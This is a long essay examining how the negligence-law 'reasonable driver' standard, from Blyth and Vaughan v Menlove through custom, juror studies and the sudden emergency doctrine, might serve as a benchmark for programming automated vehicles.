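# The reasonable-driver standard in negligence law as a benchmark for the ethics of automated vehicles

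## How negligence law judges drivers, and what an automated vehicle must decide

Negligence is the part of civil law that requires people who carelessly injure others to pay for the harm. When the injury happens on the road, courts compare the driver with a reasonable driver, an imagined careful and competent person in the same situation. This standard developed around human drivers, but it could also guide automated vehicles, meaning vehicles whose software does all the driving, at least in some places or conditions, with no human watching the road. Such a vehicle will sometimes have to accept a risk of hitting somebody, and its makers need a standard for deciding which risks are acceptable.

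An automated vehicle might be travelling at 30 mph on a two-way street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The software can brake hard and stay in its lane, but the vehicle may still hit the pedestrian, though at a lower speed. Or it can brake and swerve over the centre line, which would probably spare the pedestrian but put the vehicle in front of an occupied oncoming car. The software has perhaps a second to act, and nobody could predict the outcomes with confidence, because the pedestrian might jump back and the oncoming driver might stop in time. Would it help the programmers to ask what a reasonable driver would do?

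### What an injured person has to prove

A person who sues in negligence must prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused an injury, and there was real damage. The duty is rarely in doubt on the road, because drivers owe reasonable care to other road users generally, including pedestrians and people in oncoming cars.

A claim against a careless driver can still fail if the carelessness didn't cause the harm or if there was no harm. Suppose a human driver was reading a text message when a pedestrian stepped out too late for any driver to stop. The driver breached the duty of care but isn't liable, because paying attention would have made no difference. If the pedestrian jumps clear unhurt, there is usually no claim, however bad the driving was.

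American judges and juries split this work. The model instruction that California judges read to jurors, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), lists three findings: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff was harmed, and the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Duty is not on the list because the judge decides it. Jurors decide breach, with little guidance. The notes to the instruction quote a California appeal court as saying that courts have mostly set no standard more precise than that of a reasonably prudent person under like circumstances, because ordinary care in one case might be negligence in another.

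Of the four elements of negligence, only duty and breach can guide a vehicle's designer in advance. Duty identifies whose safety counts, and breach fixes how much care they are due. Causation and damage determine who pays, but they depend heavily on luck, which a designer cannot control. Two vehicles running the same software can make the same move on the same street, and one trip may end in a death while the other ends in a near miss.

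The classic definition of breach comes from *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co*, decided by the Court of Exchequer in 1856. The company's fire-plug, fitted to a water main, had worked well for 25 years until the exceptional frost of early 1855, when ice built up around it and the escaping water forced its way into Mr Blyth's house. A jury found for Blyth, and the company appealed. Baron Alderson defined negligence as omitting to do what a reasonable man would do, "guided upon those considerations which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs", or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not do. He said such a man would base his actions on the average temperatures of ordinary years. The company had done that, and the judges entered the verdict in its favour.

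The test concerns conduct and not results, so the company won even though its precautions failed. Another of the judges, Baron Martin, said that holding the company liable would make it an insurer. The test also requires care only against what experience would lead a prudent person to expect, which is less than what somebody could in principle have known. During argument Alderson asked whether any man could have foreseen the accident, and Blyth's lawyer answered that a scientific man could have. Blyth still lost. The exchange is awkward for makers of automated vehicles, because their products carry many more instruments than an ordinary prudent person does.

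The wording has hardly changed since. Under California's general jury instruction, which the law firm Nakase Wade reproduces in *401. Basic Standard of Care* (2020), people are negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) quote Alderson's definition before proposing that an automated vehicle should bear the same duty of care as a human driver, under a single code of conduct for both.

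### Lookout, speed and control

Jury instructions for road cases are more specific. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) requires drivers to look out for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles, and to control the speed and movement of their own vehicles. Other states list similar duties. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *13-1202. Duty of lookout and control* (2025) requires drivers to avoid endangering themselves as well as others, and the Massachusetts instruction, *Motor Vehicle Claims* (2021), adds that a driver must be more careful as harm becomes more likely.

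Old cases cited in the notes to the California instruction show some of what these duties require. Keeping a lookout includes anticipating people who have an equal right to be on the street, and a driver dazzled by the sun or oncoming headlights still has that duty. A driver who keeps to the posted speed limit can still be negligent, according to the notes to a companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 706. Basic Speed Law (Veh. Code, § 22350)*. On control, a 1959 decision, *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles*, comes very close to the example of the pedestrian and the oncoming car. The court held that ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking, "if that would be a reasonable means of avoiding the collision".

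This means that braking in lane is not always enough. But it doesn't settle whether a driver should brake or swerve, because the standard requires swerving if it is reasonable without establishing when it is. Courts also make some allowance for a driver caught in a sudden emergency, which makes the standard less strict in the situations where a programmer wants it to be precise.

The duties of lookout and speed are more helpful because they apply earlier. A driver who notices a row of parked cars, thinks about who might be behind them and slows to 20 mph may never face the choice.

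### Risk before the crash

Machine ethics tries to build artificial agents that behave morally. This requires stating what people's values are across many situations and putting them into a form that a computer can use. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014), an early paper in the field, applies machine ethics to driving. It also considers the whole drive, arguing that a vehicle allocates risk among people all the time, not only when a crash has become unavoidable.

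Goodall's argument starts from stopping times. At 100 km/h, a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight. Completely safe travel would require accurately predicting what everyone nearby will do over that period, which nobody can do on a shared road. Driving at any speed above a crawl therefore means accepting some risk to somebody. Ordinary manoeuvres also shift risk between people. A car that crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer but increases the risk to its own occupants and to oncoming traffic. Goodall counts any activity that transfers risk from one person to another as an ethical matter, whether or not the driver thinks of it that way.

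Goodall argues that software that refused all risk would have to take evasive action constantly. Drivers sometimes approach a stopped queue at speed and move into a turning lane at the last moment. Until they turn, they look the same as drivers about to cause a rear-end collision. A vehicle that dodged every such threat would be impractical and dangerous.

*Evolution of the Reasonable Automated Vehicle*, a set of slides by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, values a pedestrian's death at $10 million and multiplies that by the chance of a crash. At a 10% chance, slowing down is worth $1,000,000. At 0.001% it is worth $100, and at 0.000001% it is worth ten cents. Smith asks his audience, "Do you actually drive that cautiously?" The figures assume that slowing down always prevents the death, which overstates its value. The value falls continuously, with no natural point at which the risk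 to a person standing on the pavement becomes too small to matter, so the programmer has to choose one.

Two of Goodall's replies to objections bear directly on the use of a legal standard. The first objection is that automated vehicles will rarely be to blame for crashes. Goodall replies that avoiding liability is not the same as behaving ethically, because a vehicle should protect even people who are at fault. A pedestrian who walks out without looking may have a weak case in court, but the vehicle still has a strong duty to brake. The second objection, which he considers perhaps the strongest, is that attention to ethics delays a technology that saves lives. He replies that total deaths might fall while deaths among cyclists rise, and that the safety benefits were speculative anyway. Later evidence has weakened the point about speculative benefits. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly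 Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) says that by December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 100 million driverless miles and reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers. Goodall's concern about who benefits remains, because an overall crash rate doesn't show how risk changed for each group of road users.

### Why obeying the traffic code is not enough

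A simpler proposal is to program the vehicle only to follow the law. Goodall objected with an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a tree branch blocks the lane and nothing is coming the other way. A reasonable person would cross the double yellow line to drive round it, but a vehicle that strictly followed the law would wait until somebody cleared the branch. Legislators could write an exception, but the computer would need usable definitions of "obstruction" and "safe", and other situations would require further exceptions.

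This no longer describes what vehicles do. Waymo told Bindley that its cars cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, because the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic. The company had set out to make its cars "confidently assertive". The reasoning behind the example holds up better. When Sartor and colleagues translated the junction rules of Britain's Highway Code into logic that a program can query, they found a difference between the rules that say MUST, which rest directly on legislation, and the softer advice that a driver "should" do something or "take extra care". People use common sense to interpret such phrases, but the program may need additional rules instead.

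Allowing automated vehicles to depart from traffic rules also has drawbacks. Bindley reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, and *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes one that drove over an exploding firework on the Fourth of July with two passengers inside. A vehicle that may depart from the rules needs a further standard for when to do so, and the reasonable-driver standard might serve.

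### What a usable target has to do

A standard for blaming people after a crash can be vaguer than a target for software. A usable target has to specify what to do in every situation the vehicle meets, because even staying in the same lane at the same speed is a choice. What it specifies also has to be sensible. Goodall imagines a vehicle that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans and doesn't brake before a collision, because braking would give its passengers whiplash. Negligence law applies well to new situations, because a court can ask what a reasonable driver would have done in any of them.

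Someone must also be able to say before a crash how the vehicle should behave. Negligence law helps less here, because a verdict comes long afterwards and concerns one crash. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed panel, addressed this difficulty in its report. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) recounts that the report helped lead to the country's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act. The commission wrote that a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. Judges reach such conclusions in retrospect and in the light of special circumstances, so the conclusions do not readily turn into general rules or code. The commission was considering choices between one life and another. Rules against ordinary carelessness are easier to state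 in advance. Anyone can say that a car should slow down beside parked cars near a school, but it is harder to say by how much.

To test whether a vehicle meets the standard of a "reasonably careful" driver, engineers need speeds, distances and response times, but the phrase specifies none of these. Two juries could hear the same evidence, apply the instruction properly, and still disagree.

Finally, the target must be morally defensible. A rule can meet every other requirement and still fail this one. For example, programmers could specify in advance that the software should minimise the expected cost of damage, the software could compute this, and testers could check it. But as Goodall points out, the software would then favour hitting a motorcyclist who wears a helmet over one who doesn't, because the helmet makes an expensive brain injury less likely. Average human driving would also be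 a measurable target, but whether copying it would be defensible depends on how people drive.

### Lapses, limits and habits

Human driving involves at least three kinds of failing, and each applies differently to a machine. A lapse is a failure to use an ability one has, as when a driver approaching the same pedestrian is looking at a phone, drunk or panicking. A limit is a bound on what even an attentive human can do, such as reaction time or field of view. Even if the driver is sober and looking straight ahead, the car covers about 13 metres in every second before braking begins. A habit is a common practice that is still careless or unlawful, such as driving at 35 mph because everyone on that street does. On free-flowing 30 mph roads in 2024, 43% of car drivers broke the speed limit, according to *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*.

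Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, assigned driver-related causes to crashes in an American national survey. They estimated that if automated vehicles saw better than people and were never drunk, ill or asleep, they would avoid the 23% of crashes that involved only failures of perception and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver, but the other 67% could remain. Poor planning and decisions, including speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to 41% of all the crashes.

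The categories used by IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the study, don't match lapses, limits and habits exactly. Its perception errors include both distraction, which is a lapse, and impeded visibility, which is closer to a limit (*Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, 2020). The estimate is also a thought experiment about perfect sensors, not a record of what automated vehicles have done. Still, it seems right that many crashes would remain without drunk and distracted drivers, and that many of those come from drivers' choices.

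Human drivers' lapses don't carry over to software unless someone builds in an equivalent. Their limits carry over in part, because a vehicle can have sensors facing every way at once but still needs room to stop. Engineers can copy drivers' habits on purpose. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" function for its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software, a driver-assistance system that a human had to supervise. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph under certain conditions, including good visibility and no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians detected nearby. After meetings with the federal safety regulator, Tesla disabled the function in a recall that covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes that the function had caused.

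The case for the rolling stop has some merit. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that she does it herself, but only when it's safe. Waymo defends crossing the double yellow line in much the same way. The traffic code forbids both, yet the rolling stop seems like a bad habit and crossing the line seems like good sense. Alderson's formula doesn't obviously distinguish them, because the considerations that "ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs" might be those of the 43% who speed or those of the prudent man, who presumably does not.

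## Is the reasonable driver average or ideal?

Alderson's "prudent and reasonable man" could be an ordinary driver or a model one, and the difference can decide a case. In October 2001 a Dutch coach driver stopped before a right turn to let a mother and her five-year-old son cycle across. The mother reached the far side and made a gesture that the driver took to mean the boy was across too. He pulled away and killed the boy, who had fallen in the middle of the crossing. The driver was prosecuted under a criminal provision that Gaakeer, in *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things*, reads as covering conduct less careful than an average person's. She thinks the courts in effect compared him with the most careful person possible, apparently because a child had died. Such a person would have looked for the boy before pulling away, even though many ordinary drivers would have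 trusted the gesture.

Courts have never explicitly chosen between the average and the ideal driver in negligence cases, but they have established that a driver who does their best can still be negligent.

### Doing one's best is no defence

The leading case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. Menlove had a hay rick near the boundary of his land, close to two cottages owned by Vaughan. Over about five weeks people warned him that the hay might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. He cut a chimney through the rick as a precaution, but the hay ignited anyway and the cottages burned. The trial judge told the jurors to consider whether Menlove had shown the caution of a prudent man, and they found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, and shouldn't have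 to pay for the misfortune of not being very clever. Chief Justice Tindal replied that a standard tied to each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

The English Court of Appeal gave the same answer for drivers in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971). Mrs Weston, a learner, panicked coming out of a bend and didn't straighten the wheel. Mr Nettleship, the friend teaching her, grabbed the handbrake and tried to steer, but the car hit a lamp post and he fractured his knee. The court held her to the standard of a competent, qualified driver, although it halved his damages because he was partly to blame. Lord Denning, the senior judge, said that a learner's incompetent best was not good enough. He described the driver she had to match as someone with skill, experience and good eyesight who makes no errors of judgment, a description no real driver fits.

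Denning also said that the learner was not morally at fault but was legally liable because she was insured and the risk should fall on her. Pullar (2019) objects that this puts the victim's right to recover damages ahead of whether the driver did anything wrong. If insurance were the real reason for the standard, the standard would reflect who can afford to pay for a crash and would be a much less useful guide to how anyone should drive.

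A better reason comes from the High Court of Australia's *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Paul Imbree let a 16-year-old with no licence or learner's permit drive his four-wheel-drive on a gravel road in the Northern Territory. The boy steered around a piece of tyre, turned back sharply while accelerating, and rolled the vehicle, leaving Imbree tetraplegic. Chief Justice Gleeson dismissed insurance as a reason for a strict standard. Cars, including those driven by learners, can kill people who cannot protect themselves, and he thought this danger explained both the care that courts demand and the insurance that legislatures require.

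Australian courts had also tried the alternative from 1986, when *Cook v Cook* held that a learner owed a supervising passenger only the care of an inexperienced driver. Four judges applied that test to Imbree's crash before the case reached the High Court, and Gleeson noted that they reached four different results. The High Court overruled *Cook* and returned to a single "reasonable driver" standard, with no adjustment for experience.

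This part of the doctrine carries over well to automated vehicles. A company with an early version of its software is much like Mrs Weston. It could truthfully say that the software performs as well as it currently can and will improve with practice, but a pedestrian on a crossing has no reason to accept a lower standard in the meantime. An objective standard also lets testers hold every developer to the same standard.

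### Drivers who don't know that they are ill

Courts make one exception for the individual driver's condition. In *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), a motorist crashed while having a stroke without realising it. The judge said that a driver escapes liability only if his actions were "wholly beyond his control", as when he suddenly falls unconscious. A driver who kept some control, however imperfect, was still liable if he drove below the standard.

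In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1997), the Court of Appeal considered a lorry driver, Terence Tarleton, who failed to take a bend and crashed into the Mansfields' shop. He had already had two minor incidents that day, and he didn't know that a tumour was starving his brain of glucose. The court saw no reason to require a sudden blackout for a driver to escape liability, so long as he was unaware of his condition. Lord Justice Leggatt compared Tarleton with a reasonably competent driver who doesn't know that he is or may be ill. Ignoring Tarleton's condition, he said, would have imposed strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

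The concession is narrow. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015) the Court of Appeal refused it to a man with schizophrenia who had set himself on fire and burned his nephew, because it found that his mind still directed his actions. Pullar argues that this contradicts *Mansfield*, since neither man had the kind of control that makes blame appropriate, and he wants Parliament to let judges excuse some mentally ill defendants. He may well be right about blame, but his argument also seems to excuse Menlove, who couldn't help his poor judgment either. Pullar answers that a foolish person can still control himself rationally, and a court would have to draw that line case by case.

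An undetected fault in an automated vehicle, such as a sensor that slowly loses range, is the closest equivalent to Tarleton's illness. Tarleton couldn't monitor his blood sugar while driving, but engineers can make a vehicle test its sensors continuously and pull over when they degrade. If they leave this out, their ignorance of the fault is a much weaker excuse than his.

### The lapse that nobody can avoid

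The law makes no such concession to a healthy driver whose attention slips for a moment. Grady (1994) explains why this is odd in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*. Some precautions, such as fitting good brakes, last once taken. Others, such as looking in the mirror or checking the kerb for pedestrians, need repeating, and no human repeats them perfectly.

Suppose that a trip calls for 500 such checks, and that an excellent driver makes 99.9% of them. She misses an average of one check every two trips, or about 300 a year if she makes 600 trips. Almost all of these misses are harmless. But if one coincides with a pedestrian stepping out, the court will consider whether a reasonable driver would have been looking at that moment, and will usually find that she would have. The 299,700 checks she made that year are no defense. Grady calls such failures compliance errors and argues that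 courts rarely excuse them, even when no reasonable amount of extra effort would have eliminated them. In this respect negligence law, which officially requires fault, comes close to strict liability.

Courts have a practical reason not to excuse a rare lapse, because a judge sees only one crash, has no record of how often the driver normally looks, and any careless driver could claim that this was the exception. The rule is still harsh. Gleeson conceded in *Imbree* that motorists must pay for all the harm their negligence causes, however slight their moral fault, and that few could afford the damages that a moment's inattention can lead to. Damages in that case came to more than A$9.5 million, before a reduction for Imbree's own share of the fault.

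However, judges don't treat every failure to see something as a lapse. American courts sometimes let a jury find that a reasonable person could have forgotten a known danger. And a driver who is sensibly looking in one place can't also be looking in another. A 2009 High Court judgment describes an earlier case in which the Court of Appeal completely cleared a bus driver whom the trial judge had blamed for not keeping an eye on his nearside mirror. The Court of Appeal warned that fine distinctions drawn with hindsight could turn reasonable care into "a guarantee of the claimant's safety".

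So the legal driver has ordinary eyesight and reactions but almost never fails to use them, which makes him more consistent than any real driver. That standard suits a machine quite well, because software doesn't get bored or distracted. But software makes mistakes of its own. A vision system might miss one pedestrian in every hundred thousand, and its developer might say, correctly, that few people do as well. Grady's excellent driver would still lose her case if she made the same argument.

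### What everybody else does

A habit is harder to judge than a lapse, because the driver can point to all the other people who do the same thing. The classic American case on this defence concerns tugboats. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them called the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs on the route had heard the forecast and taken shelter. The owners' best argument was that tugs did not generally carry receivers. Judge Learned Hand rejected it in 1932, because a whole industry might have been slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. He wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

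Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American law on civil wrongs, gives the modern rule on custom. Following a custom is evidence that a person was not negligent, but a jury may still find negligence. Departing from a custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but doesn't prove it. This seems about right. If nearly everybody takes a precaution, it must be practical. If almost nobody does, it may be more expensive or less useful than it looks after an accident. But a custom can develop because the people who benefit from it are not the people who get hurt. Pedestrians, for example, have no say in how fast drivers like to go.

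A court can therefore find a driver negligent for doing 35 mph in a 30 mph street, even though 43% of car drivers break the limit on such roads. He is in a worse position than the tug owners, who broke no law by sailing without radios. In most American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself, so he cannot defend himself by showing that other drivers do the same. But California leaves the effect of breaking certain speed limits to the jury, and English courts treat speeding as evidence of negligence, not proof. Keeping to the limit is not a complete defence, according to the notes to California's jury instructions.

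The extra 5 mph matters more than it may seem to the driver. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 mph stops in about 26 metres. A car that starts at 35 mph is still doing about 22 mph at that point. A pedestrian standing just beyond it would be untouched by the first car but badly hurt or killed by the second.

### What jurors think "reasonable" means

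If custom is only evidence, someone has to decide how much it counts, and in America that is usually a jury. Legal scholars have long disagreed about what standard jurors should apply. Some take reasonable conduct to be average conduct, and often cite Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that living in society requires "a certain average of conduct". Others think it means good conduct, whatever most people do. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, argues for a mixture of the two and reads Holmes the same way, since Holmes was describing the habits of prudent people, not of everyone.

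British judges lean firmly towards the second view. In the UK Supreme Court's *Healthcare at Home Ltd v The Common Services Agency (Scotland)* (2014), Lord Reed placed the reasonable man among the many legal fictions who ride the Clapham omnibus, an imaginary London bus whose passengers stand for ordinary people. Cooper, in *Road traffic accident update*, tells lawyers who handle crashes that nobody should try to establish the reasonable man's views by evidence, which would rule out a survey of motorists.

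Tobia surveyed 48 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to find out how potential jurors use the word "reasonable." He asked them for the reasonable quantity of 20 things, such as the number of calories a person eats in a day, and compared their answers with the average and ideal quantities that participants in an earlier study had given for the same things. For 17 of the 20, the mean "reasonable" answer fell between the average and the ideal. By chance, this should happen for about a third of the items.

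In a second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were on a jury, and the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 18 of the 20. The third experiment used 217 people and 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes. Separate groups estimated the average, the ideal, the reasonable and the "legally reasonable" amount of each. Both kinds of reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13. For example, people put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal at seven and the legally reasonable delay at ten.

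Tobia used a regression to estimate how strongly the average and the ideal each predicted the reasonable amount. In the third experiment, among people who imagined themselves as jurors, the ideal had a weight of 0.65 and the average 0.36. Among those who had no legal instructions, the average added so little that the evidence only slightly favoured a hybrid of the two over the ideal alone. The hybrid is therefore better supported for legal judgments than for reasonableness in general, and on the items most like lawsuits it is closer to the ideal.

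None of this research was about driving. If the pattern carried over, jurors who believed that people drive down a certain street at 35 mph and ought to drive at 25 would call some speed in between reasonable, probably nearer to 25. Even then, a programmer couldn't work out that speed from traffic data, because Tobia measured what people *believe* the average to be, which may be wrong.

Later evidence is mixed. Jaeger (2021) ran four experiments in which people's judgments consistently depended on how others behaved, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. That fits the *Restatement*'s willingness to let jurors hear about custom, but suggests they may give it more weight than Learned Hand would have wanted. Tobia (2026) reviews the newer evidence in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and still favours an intermediate standard over intuitive cost-benefit analysis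 or a demanding moral test. However, some linguistic evidence against the hybrid view suggests that people mostly use "reasonable" to approve of conduct, not to describe it.

*Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* (Kneer, 2022) reports three studies suggesting that people's judgments of what was reasonable depend on how things turned out. This is the most troubling result for anyone who wants a target for software. In *Blyth* the judges insisted that the test concerns conduct, not results. If jurors can't separate the two, they may decide that a vehicle passing a child at a certain distance drove reasonably if nothing happened but unreasonably if the child stumbled. Gaakeer suspected something similar of the Dutch judges, so the problem may not be confined to juries.

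### Efficiency or equal freedom

How jurors reason doesn't settle how they should reason, and there are two main philosophical accounts of how they should. The economic account, expressed in the Hand formula, holds that a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The other account draws on Kant, and its best-known defenders are the legal philosophers Arthur Ripstein and Ernest Weinrib. They see reasonable care as fair terms between two people, each entitled to go about their business and to be reasonably safe from the other. If the driver's own abilities or convenience set the standard, he alone would decide how safe the pedestrian was, but nobody could drive if the pedestrian were entitled to perfect safety. The standard therefore has to be the same for both, which is why it didn't matter that Menlove had honestly done his best.

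Weinrib adds that the wrong the defendant does and the wrong the plaintiff suffers are the same injustice, so a court should ignore any reason that concerns only one party, such as Mrs Weston's insurance. Pullar uses this idea for the opposite purpose, arguing that if a mentally ill defendant has done no wrong, then the victim has suffered none. The theory therefore supports the objective standard only with the added premise that a person can wrong somebody without being to blame for it.

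An economist has some difficulty justifying liability when Grady's excellent driver has a lapse, because she has already taken all the care that is worth taking. The usual defence of holding her liable is that courts cannot cheaply measure how often any driver lapses. A Kantian can justify liability more easily because, in the Kantian view, the pedestrian was entitled to a driver who was looking.

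The economic and Kantian accounts also differ on speeding. Suppose that 10,000 drivers each save 20 seconds by passing a school at 35 mph. An economist would add this up to about 56 hours and weigh it against the expected injuries. Ripstein and Weinrib would reject this calculation, because the child at the kerb faces one driver at a time, and saving 20 seconds is a poor reason to endanger her. Their view seems closer to how most people would want a vehicle to treat their own children. But driving at 20 mph also puts the child at some risk for the driver's convenience, and the Kantian account doesn't specify the speed at which the risk becomes unfair. A programmer has to set a speed, and the economic account at least offers a way to calculate one.

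### The habits that get through

American juries normally return a verdict without giving reasons. If all twelve jurors drive at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, they may decide that a defendant who did the same was careful enough, and nobody will know whether they were applying the standard or excusing their own habit. In England and Wales, a judge decides nearly every road claim without a jury and has to explain the decision in writing, including any finding that a common habit was careful enough.

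Neither system excuses many lapses. Reading a phone, driving drunk and dozing off are all breaches, and so is panic, except where courts make allowance for an emergency. Jurors are more likely to excuse things they do themselves and don't consider dangerous, such as going a few miles an hour over the limit or following the car in front a little too closely. Driving past a row of parked cars at a full 30 mph may be the hardest habit to exclude, because it is common and breaks no speed limit, and a developer who copied it could cite both facts in court.

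## The allowance for sudden emergencies

In November 1990, Elmo Knutson was driving through Phoenix when Theresa Magnusson pulled out of a shopping centre and drove towards him in his lane. Knutson accelerated and swerved left over the double yellow line. He missed Magnusson but hit an oncoming pickup, seriously injuring its driver, Bruce Myhaver. Although crossing into oncoming traffic is almost always negligent, the jury cleared Knutson, and the Arizona Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Myhaver v. Knutson* (Feldman, 1997).

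The trial judge had instructed the jurors on the sudden emergency doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts compare a person's conduct in an unexpected emergency with what a reasonable person would do in the same emergency. No other part of negligence law bears so directly on the choice between braking and swerving. But the doctrine is hard to apply to an automated vehicle, because the people who write its software aren't in an emergency when they write it.

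### The rule, and a taxi with no driver

The standard American wording is in section 296 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965. If an emergency calls for a rapid decision, that fact counts in deciding whether the person's choice was reasonable. The official comment explains that somebody who must choose at once has "no time to make an accurate forecast" of the effects. That person may therefore escape liability for a choice they should have rejected if they had had time to think. A person who behaves well during the emergency may still be liable for negligently causing it.

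Section 9 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) treats an unexpected emergency that requires a rapid response as one of the circumstances to consider when deciding whether somebody acted as a reasonably careful person would. The section therefore applies the general rule in section 3, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, which requires reasonable care "under all the circumstances".

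The doctrine began as a protection for victims. According to Dog Bite Law's *Sudden Emergency Doctrine*, an English court in *Jones v. Boyce* (1816) let a passenger sue after he jumped from a carriage that seemed about to crash but never did. Victims needed this protection because, at the time, a person whose own carelessness had contributed to their injury could recover nothing. Later, people who had injured others began to rely on the doctrine too.

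American law students still read a 1941 New York case about a taxi driver's response to a sudden emergency. Casebriefs' *Cordas v. Peerless Transp. Co* and Studybuddy Pro's *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co* summarise the facts for them. An armed robber, chased by his victim, got into the taxi and demanded that the driver take him away. The driver jumped out while the cab was still running. It rolled onto the pavement and hurt Mrs Cordas and her two infant children, who sued the taxi company. The court dismissed the claim because it judged the driver's conduct by the circumstances he was in.

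Leaving a running taxi to steer itself is terrible driving, so it takes strong circumstances to excuse it. The driver had only a moment to decide, was presumably terrified, and was in danger of being killed. That danger would have mattered even if he had been calm and had an hour to think. An empty automated taxi has no driver to save and feels no terror, so nothing could justify its giving up control of the steering and brakes. If it carried passengers, the danger to them would still matter.

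### Emergencies that don't qualify

Drivers get no benefit from the doctrine if their own negligence helped to cause the emergency, as the Arizona Supreme Court acknowledged in *Petefish by and Through Clancy v. Dawe* (1983). A speeding driver who comes round a bend and finds a stopped lorry can't use the short time he had to react as an excuse, because he would have had more at a lawful speed.

The doctrine also doesn't cover emergencies that a driver should be ready for. Feldman quotes a leading textbook, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, which says that any driver must be prepared for people and obstacles to appear suddenly in the road, and that a driver who sees a child on the kerb may have to anticipate a dash into the street. In an earlier Arizona case, *Rosen v. Knaub*, a truck hit a 16-year-old who was skateboarding at night. The trial judge told the jurors that drivers needn't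 anticipate the sudden appearance of children in ordinary circumstances. The state's Supreme Court held that this was wrong, since an event can be both unusual and foreseeable.

On this view, a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars may not be a sudden emergency in the legal sense. A driver who has had some warning may not be facing one either. New York Appellate Digest's *Emergency Doctrine Not Applicable to Striking Plaintiff's Decedent's Body in Roadway* describes a woman who saw brake lights and hazard flashers ahead and slowed, but continued at about 50 mph and struck a body in the road. An appeal court refused to clear her without a trial.

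The driver's response to the emergency must also be reasonable. In *Lake v. Holzer*, a driver on Broadway in New York mounted the raised median and hit a pedestrian standing on it. The driver lost, for the reason given in the title of Pospis Law's *Median Jump to Avoid Fender-Bender Unreasonable; Emergency Doctrine Inapplicable* (2015). Under this decision, nobody should drive at a person to avoid minor damage to a car. A programmer can use it more easily than most decisions because it compares two outcomes.

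### Why some courts stopped telling juries about it

Several American courts now reject or discourage a separate jury instruction on emergencies. In the Alaska Supreme Court case *Lyons v. Midnight Sun Transportation Services, Inc.* (1996), Esther Hunter-Lyons pulled out of a parking lot in front of a truck. Its driver, David Jette, braked and steered left, but she kept moving in the same direction and the truck hit her van broadside, killing her. Her husband's expert said that Jette might have been driving 53 mph in a 35 mph zone, and that the truck would have missed her if he had stayed in his lane. The defense's expert said that steering left was a normal response and generally the safest one.

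The jury decided that Jette had been negligent but that his negligence hadn't caused the death. The emergency instruction couldn't have affected the finding on causation, so the verdict stood. But the judges called the instruction "a generally useless appendage to the law of negligence". Jurors already have to consider what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances, including any emergency. Singling out the emergency might suggest to them that one side is less to blame.

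Colorado went further and abolished the doctrine. Michael Johnson lost control on ice near Telluride and slid into Richard Bedor's car. Ice formed there regularly in winter, and Johnson knew there might be some. Disputed evidence also suggested that he had been speeding, drinking or both. The jury heard the emergency instruction and cleared him. Rice (2013), in *Bedor v. Johnson*, ordered a new trial and gave four ways in which the instruction could mislead jurors. They might take it as the judge's own finding that an emergency had occurred and that Johnson hadn't caused it. The instruction didn't define "sudden emergency". Jurors might infer that emergencies call for less care. They might also focus on what Johnson did on the ice and forget how he had been driving before he reached it.

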